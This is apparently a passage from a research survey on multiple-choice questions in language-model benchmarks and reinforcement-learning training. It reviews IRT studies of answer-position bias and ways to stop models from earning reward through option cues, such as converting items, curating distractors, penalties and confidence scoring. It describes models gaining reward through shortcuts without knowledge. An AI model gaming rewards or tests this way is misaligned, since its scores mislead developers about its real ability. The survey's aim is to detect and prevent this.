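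Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did the study closest to this subject, *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. They analyzed answers to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and estimated how much better or worse each model did when the correct answer was, for example, "Yes" or option A. On one yes-or-no task, a model called BgGPT got all 122 items right when the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Another model got every "No" item right and every "Yes" item wrong. Both scored about 50%, roughly what random guessing would produce.

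Such tendencies can strongly affect rankings. Two models, which Luo and colleagues call Phi and DeepSeek, differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of these tendencies, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 17 models twice, once by how they chose among option letters and once based on the text of the options. A similar adjustment reduced the agreement between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. "Yes" items may also differ from "No" items in content, so part of the effect could reflect real ability.

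| Study | Language models | Items | What the researchers estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 | Six benchmarks | Ability, difficulty and discrimination |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | 41,871 | Ability, difficulty, discrimination, c and an upper limit on success |
| Land and Bikel | 114 | 20,986 | The same |
| Dhar and colleagues | About 100 | 250 in mathematics and 400 from MMLU, in several languages | Ability and difficulty, with and without discrimination and c |
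| Paquin and Jain | 1,000 | 14,042 | Ability, difficulty and discrimination, with one ability or two |
| Fei and colleagues | 189 | 31,554 | Ability, the appeal of each option, position preference and guessing |
| Luo and colleagues | 1,348 | 5,761 | Ability, difficulty and success on particular correct answers |

No published study appears to have used IRT to isolate test-wiseness in language models, or to look for DIF in models before and after reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues come closest, but the tendency they studied, doing well when the answer is "Yes", is more like a letter preference than skill at using cues.

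Paquin and Jain offer some indirect evidence that the options matter. Eight features of the options explained about 7% of the variation in the difficulty of MMLU items, compared with 3% for nine features of the stem. Items were easier when the key was closer in meaning to the stem than the distractors were, and harder when a distractor closely resembled the key. The first pattern could come from a cue, or from distractors so far off topic that anyone with a little knowledge could reject them.

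### Do language models meet the assumptions?

IRT works best with many independent test-takers, but language models are often closely related. Only 869 of Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of family and size. Models built from the same base tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them increases apparent precision faster than real precision. To deal with this, Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar.

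Zhou and colleagues had the opposite problem, with just 12 models. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so many of their 41,871 items must have had identical records. The estimates of c stayed fairly stable when they used only some of the items, but this doesn't show whether the estimates would be stable with different models.

Researchers can't make up for having too few models by sampling the same ones repeatedly. Suppose they collect 16 responses per item from each of 20 models, and responses from the same model have a correlation of 0.8. The 320 sets of answers contain about as much information as answers from 25 independent test-takers, because 320/(1 + 15 × 0.8) ≈ 25. Repeated samples do help measure how reliably each model answers.

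The lower asymptote, c, is especially hard to estimate, as Fei and colleagues note, because only weak test-takers provide much information about it. If a study includes ten models that weak, the standard error of c is about 0.14 when its true value is 0.25. That is almost as large as the difference between 0.25 and 0.40 in the worked example. Pooling many items with the same suspected cue would give a much better estimate.

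Some researchers fix c at the chance rate instead of estimating it, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does. This makes the other estimates more stable, but a cue can no longer be detected through c. Any extra success must then show up elsewhere, for example as higher ability or lower difficulty.

IRT also assumes local independence, which means that once we account for ability, a test-taker's success on one item doesn't predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a language model can violate this even if it has no memory of earlier items. For instance, if some models prefer long options, their results on all items whose correct option is long will tend to rise together. Researchers can look for such clusters as a sign of a shared cue.

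The clusters become much harder to see if nearly every item shares the cue. Skill at using the cue then raises scores on almost every item, and the formula counts that skill as part of ability. A DIF test may even wrongly suggest that the few items without the cue are unfair to the trained models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The paper interprets this factor as general capability, but the statistics alone can't rule out a contribution from test-taking skill. Testing more models on the same items wouldn't settle this. The scale needs some items on which the cue can't help, such as stem-only questions or items with balanced cues.

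## Which changes to questions or rewards reduce the problem?

To stop a model from learning to exploit answer options, developers can change the questions, the reward, or how they present the options. Each change blocks only some of the ways to earn a reward without knowledge.

| Change | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop multiple-choice items | All cues in the options | Open questions with guessable answers | Lost training data |
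| Convert them to open questions | All cues in the options | Hints in the stem or the new wording | Lost items, altered meaning, harder grading |
| Strengthen the distractors | Easy elimination | Lucky guesses, cues in the new options | Distractors that are also correct |
| Deduct marks for wrong letters | The advantage of blind guessing over abstaining | Cues that beat chance | Works only if the model sometimes abstains |
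| Reward accurate confidence | Overconfident guesses | A smaller reward for using cues | A more complicated reward |
| Show options separately or late | Comparing options, or working backwards from them | Giveaways within a single option | More steps per question |

### Dropping or converting the questions

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes the strictest approach. The developers excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions because faulty reasoning too often passes the check. They also had a model guess the answers to the remaining questions without writing any reasoning, and removed every question it got right at least once in eight tries.

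That filter would have removed most multiple-choice items anyway. If a model guesses blindly eight times, the chance that at least one guess is right is about 90% with four options and 57% with ten. For an open question that the model guesses correctly 1% of the time, the chance is only about 8%.

But the filter can't distinguish a guess from knowledge. An instant answer to a hard mathematics problem is suspicious, but recall is the normal way to answer a factual question. In medicine or law, the filter would remove many facts that the model already recalls some of the time. This might not matter much, because the most useful training questions in *Beyond Reasoning* were ones the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts, and most of those would pass the filter.

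*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on the model that Guo and colleagues call Seed-Thinking-v1.5, describes converting multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to prevent guessing. Over 80% of the source problems were mathematics, which suits this conversion because the answers are usually numbers or formulas.

Developers of specialist models also convert multiple-choice exam questions into open ones. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) includes instructions for a language model to rewrite each medical item as an open question with a short standard answer. In finance, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to convert exam items for *FEVO*, sometimes turning one item's options into several open questions. They kept 32,000 questions after checking that each was clear, solvable and complete and had an answer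 that a grader could verify.

*Lingshu* (2025) reports on a medical model for text and images whose developers converted multiple-choice items to open-ended questions when the answer was a word or phrase, but kept enough multiple-choice items to balance the two formats. They also limited yes-or-no questions to 5% of the 100,000 training examples.

### What conversion costs

Many multiple-choice questions can't be answered without their options. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated that only 48.9% of a sample of MMLU-Pro questions could stand alone, compared with 44.1% for MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. *Med-R$^3$* (2025), which describes training a medical model that looks up documents, gives rules for rejecting unsuitable questions, including ambiguous questions, those whose answer is a range, and negative questions, such as those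 asking for the "least likely" option.

In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) also discarded open questions with answers longer than ten words, because a simple program can't grade them reliably. That rule would exclude the earlier warfarin item, whose correct answer has 18 words. The rule favors questions that ask for a name or a number over ones that ask for an explanation.

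Rewriting can fix an item but may change what it tests. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the original question asks what Goya was doing when he created a particular work. The options are living in exile in England, serving as a soldier, working as court painter to the king of Spain, and studying in Rome. The rewritten question asks what "professional position" he held, which rules out exile and study and points toward the best-known fact about his career.

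Another of their examples shows both a benefit and a risk of removing options. The task is to find a refrigeration system's coefficient of performance (the heat it removes divided by the power it uses) and the power it needs to remove 150 kW of heat. The options are 4.07 and 31.8 kW; 4.97 and 33.8 kW; and 4.87 and 30.8 kW. By definition, the two numbers must multiply to 150, and only the last pair does. A student who knows the definition can choose correctly without analyzing the system.

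The open version removes this shortcut. But it also repeats an apparent misprint in the original, which gives the temperature of the cold side as 212°C, probably instead of −12°C. A model that correctly solves the problem as printed can't reach the reference answer, so it would get no reward for sound reasoning.

Open answers are also harder to grade. ByteDance tested two grading models on 456 difficult, human-labeled cases that it had selected because the first model handled them inconsistently, such as whether 2¹⁹ matches 524288. The first model was right on 82.7% of them, and the second, which reasoned before judging, was right on 99.3%. On their own training examples, the first was right more than 98% of the time and the second more than 99%. The second model needs far more computing power.

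Scoring methods that need less computation make other mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, trained a video model mainly on open questions and scored its answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences two texts share. Under their formula, the wrong answer "penicillin by injection" would earn about 0.61 out of 1 if the correct answer were "penicillin by mouth". Exact matching can instead reject correct answers. Akter and colleagues point out that their program would reject "the sky is generally blue most times" if the reference were "Sky is blue".

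Liu and colleagues reduce these errors by sorting questions before rewriting them. Programs grade answers that are numbers, short keywords or lists of true-or-false judgments, and a language model grades only the remaining 4–28% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Of 600 responses, this system graded 98.5% correctly, compared with 97.3% for a language model that graded everything. It accepted 0.3% of wrong answers, while the language model alone accepted 2.0%.

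### What conversion does to scores

Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of subjects, once with answer options on the multiple-choice questions and once without them. Removing the options raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 55.66% to 56.87%, and they attribute the gain to fewer lucky guesses. But more than half of it came from two mathematics tests, one of which has only 40 problems, and the mathematics training questions were open-ended in both runs. The average gain on the other five tests was 0.8 percentage points.

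The source of the questions mattered much more. Training only on multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 48.3% to 22.0%. Training only on multiple-choice questions written by language models raised it from 48.3% to 54.2%.

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model, on either multiple-choice questions or open versions of them. They tested the models in both formats, which makes their experiment more informative. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks in their original multiple-choice form and rewritten as open questions.

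| Training questions | 3B, multiple choice | 3B, rewritten | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice plus other open questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Multiple-choice training raised scores on multiple-choice tests but lowered them on the rewritten versions. Training on rewritten questions raised scores on both. Liu and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice rewards reinforce shortcuts tied to the answer options.

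Answer format could explain part of the difference. The rewritten tests require particular layouts, such as two numbers separated by a comma or a list of true-or-false judgments. A model trained on rewritten questions has practiced following such instructions, while a model that has practiced giving single letters may have become worse at it.

Another of their comparisons supports this explanation. The researchers removed the options from questions that needed no rewriting. On these questions, multiple-choice training lowered the 7B model's MMLU-Pro score by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.6 on the rewritten benchmark. The 3B model lost 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.2 on MMMU. But the 7B model lost 4.3 points on MMMU, so layout may not explain the entire decline. None of these open-ended scores rose, although the multiple-choice scores on the same questions rose by 0.2 to 7.9 points,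 so the training apparently taught the models little that they could use without options.

### Keeping the options and improving the distractors

Guo and colleagues argue that conversion discards useful information. Experts often base distractors on common misconceptions, and a model that chooses one gets direct feedback on that mistake. Research on students gives this view some support, since plausible distractors helped them remember related facts.

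Their alternative, Iterative Distractor Curation, keeps the stem and the key but replaces weak distractors before RLVR begins:

1. The model that they plan to train answers the item several times, giving only a letter. A distractor counts as effective if the model chooses it at least once.
2. A language model writes replacements for the ineffective distractors, and a separate check rejects any that mean the same as the key.
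3. The first model answers the new version, and the procedure keeps the replacements that it chooses at least once.
4. When all the distractors are effective, the language model proposes another one. It replaces the weakest distractor if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
5. After seven rounds, the procedure picks the version with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it picks the one that the model got wrong most often.

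Guo and colleagues compared this method with three kinds of conversion, using medical questions from MedQA. The table gives average accuracy on five medical tests.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions left out | 40.89% | 50.91% |
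| Rewritten as open questions | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Training on the curated items instead of the originals added 1.7 percentage points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The researchers' headline gains of just over 3 points are relative to the untrained models. The curated results were similar when the researchers repeated the training, averaging 42.55% and 51.83% over three runs.

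But four of the five tests are multiple choice, and the fifth, PubMedQA, accepts only yes, no or maybe. These formats favor models that practiced choosing among options, so the comparison can't show which method teaches more medicine. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model trained on multiple choice scored 1 point higher on tests of this kind than the one trained on rewritten questions, but 9 points lower on the open tests.

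In 200 pairs of responses, curation reduced the spurious reward rate from 0.260 to 0.110. Curating about 10,000 questions took roughly an hour and a half on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training itself. The distractors don't need to come from a stronger model, since Llama did slightly better with its own (52.49%) than with those of any larger model.

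Curation should also weaken some cues besides easy elimination. If the model tends to choose long options, it will often pick long distractors, and curation will keep them. But curation can't weaken cues that the model discovers during training, because the distractors are fixed before training starts. One such cue could be the writing style of the language model that wrote the distractors, which Chandak and colleagues suspect was a cue in MMLU-Pro.

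A more serious danger is that the procedure favors distractors that are actually correct. A second acceptable treatment would attract a knowledgeable model and so look like an excellent distractor. The equivalence check might not catch it, because the check is instructed to reject a distractor only if it means the same as the key, and training would then penalize a right answer.

The paper's worked example, about a patient who develops a new heart murmur after a heart attack, raises further doubts. The original distractors never fooled the model. After several rounds of replacement, the three final distractors match the originals word for word, but the paper labels them effective. Either the paper misprints the original item, or the measured strength of a distractor varies considerably between sets of samples.

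### Penalties for wrong answers

Some four-option exams deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so a blind guess scores zero on average. Following a cue that is right 40% of the time still scores an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. A deduction of 2/3 would reduce that average to zero, but it would also discourage someone who had used real knowledge to rule out one distractor from answering.

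In GRPO, a deduction has no effect at all if every response is simply right or wrong, because the algorithm rescales the rewards. Suppose a share m of the responses is correct and each wrong one loses k marks. Then

mean = m − k(1 − m)

standard deviation = (1 + k)√(m(1 − m))

A correct response's reward is (1 + k)(1 − m) above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + k, so the advantage doesn't change. In the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight, the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58 whether a wrong letter loses no marks, a third of a mark or ten marks.

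Some versions of the algorithm, including the leave-one-out method that Guo and colleagues used, don't divide by the standard deviation. In these versions, a deduction makes each update larger but still doesn't change which responses the update favors. Med-RLVR, which was trained with a different algorithm, became slightly less accurate when its developers deducted marks.

Deducting marks for wrong answers can change what the model learns if it can also abstain and score zero. Suppose the model abstains in four of eight responses and answers in the other four. The table shows how those four answers do on average over many items when a wrong answer loses a third of a mark.

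| What the four answers do | Average mark | Average advantage in GRPO | Average advantage without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess blindly and independently | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |
| All follow a cue that is right 40% of the time | 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

GRPO discourages both habits, even though following the cue earns more marks than abstaining. When a group's four answers all agree, the group contains only two different rewards, one for answering and one for abstaining. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards preserves which is higher but not by how much, so the answers get +1 when they are right and −1 when they are wrong. Training therefore favors abstaining unless the answers are right more than half the time. This would suppress weak cues, but also partial knowledge that is right 40% of the time. Without the division, use of the cue continues to spread.

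None of this works if the model never abstains, because there is no abstention to reinforce. The instructions have to allow the model to abstain, and it may need some examples of abstaining first.

Developers can also make lucky guesses less likely to earn a reward by requiring a second model to choose correctly too. Zhang and colleagues did this for EVA, using another copy of the base model that saw the question and the last video frames EVA had retrieved. On a four-option item, two independent blind guesses are both right only one time in 16. But if both models follow the same cue, they will tend to be right on the same items, so the check removes luck much more effectively than test-wiseness. Multiple-choice items made up only about 10% of EVA's reinforcement learning data, partly because its developers found that writing balanced options often introduces cues.

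### Rewards for accurate confidence

A test-taker can report how confident they are instead of either answering or abstaining. In the 1960s, the researchers Emir Shuford and Edward Massengill studied tests in which students divided their confidence among the options. They and their colleagues worked out what statisticians call proper scoring rules, under which students do best by reporting what they really believe.

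One such rule applies to a model that gives a letter and a confidence q between 0 and 1:

score = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the letter is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the letter has a chance p of being right, the model does best by reporting q = p, which earns p² on average. The model therefore averages 1 when it knows the answer with certainty, 0.16 when a cue gives it a 40% chance of being right, and 0.0625 when it guesses blindly among four options.

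Another rule has the model assign a probability to every option, then scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. A model that relies on the 40% cue scores best by putting 0.4 on the option the cue points to and 0.2 on each of the others. For each rule, the table shows the cue's gain over blind guessing as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Scoring rule | Share earned by a 40% cue |
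|---|---|
| One mark for a correct letter | 20% |
| The same, with a deduction of 1/3 | 20% |
| Letter and confidence | 10% |
| Logarithm of the probability on the key | 4% |

Confidence scoring makes a weak cue much less valuable relative to knowledge, but never worthless. GRPO could cancel some of this benefit because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When every response to an item relies on cues or guesses, this would magnify small differences in score to the usual size.

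A test-wise model can still report its confidence accurately. For example, it might pick the longest option and report a 40% chance of being right because it has learned that the longest option is correct 40% of the time. That estimate helps someone decide whether to trust the answer, but the model can produce it without knowledge of the subject.

*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) uses proper scoring rules to train a small model to send court documents to the right office. The model gives a probability for each option, including "none of these", and writes no reasoning. The researchers apply the rules directly instead of through reinforcement learning, arguing that both methods have the same optimum but the direct one is less noisy. An early version agreed with the language model already in use on 91% of new documents, but this doesn't show how often its choices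 were correct.

They also cite a test of Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities. About half of its answers changed when the testers swapped the words "yes" and "no" between the criteria, so the calibration training had not stopped it from relying on labels.

### Showing the options separately or later

Many cues work only if the test-taker can compare options. Willing's students gained less from cues when they saw one option at a time. This format hides which option is longest or the odd one out, but test-takers can still see cues within an option, such as the word "always".

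Antunes and colleagues build part of this separation into their model. It processes each option separately, so the order of the options can't affect its answer. But a later component compares the options, so the model could still learn to prefer the longest one.

A simpler approach is to show the model all the options and require it to judge each one correctly as true or false. Liu and colleagues do this for questions that need their options. In tests on a harder version of MMMU, seven models marked more than one option as true in 63–86% of their wrong answers, so they were evidently not relying on the fact that only one could be true.

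If a multiple-choice item is turned into a list of statements to mark true or false, training might still teach models to pick one option from several, because every such list contains exactly one true statement. Including some lists with no true statements, or with several, would prevent that. Presenting each option in a separate prompt would prevent direct comparison, but with four options per item, a model that always answered "false" would be right three times out of four, so the reward would have to give more weight to the true statements.

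Developers could also make the model answer the question before it sees the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-form ability when models reasoned before seeing the options. In training, this would stop a model from working backwards from the options, and a program could still check the final letter. But a model that had failed to find an answer could still use a cue to choose the letter. To prevent this, a separate model could match the written answer to an option and give no reward if none fits. Like conversion, this method works only for questions that make sense without the options.

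### Turning open tasks into choices

Some researchers want to extend multiple choice to tasks that have no reference answer, such as creative writing and advice. Developers usually train on these tasks with a reward model, whose scores can also be exploited. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model a request and two existing responses, and rewarded it for choosing the one that the dataset marked as better. They used about 20,000 pairs, put the responses in random order, and removed pairs that the model already judged correctly more than 85% of the time.

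The next tests had the models write their own responses. On seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and following instructions, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 3.29 points higher on average than one trained with a reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.6 points, while a model that doesn't reason before answering gained only 0.50.

These results suggest that practice at choosing between options can improve what a model writes when it has no options, which multiple-choice tests alone can't show. But the average combines scores on different scales, with one benchmark scored out of 10 and others out of 100, so some benchmarks count far more than others. The researchers also added a small amount of ordinary reward-model training, because the model's responses became very short when they rewarded only choices.

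With only two options, a model that guesses blindly also earns a reward half the time, and pairs of responses can contain cues to which one is better. If the better response is usually the longer one, a model could learn to choose by length. Unlike a medical exam, a writing task has no independently correct answer that would reveal the mistake.
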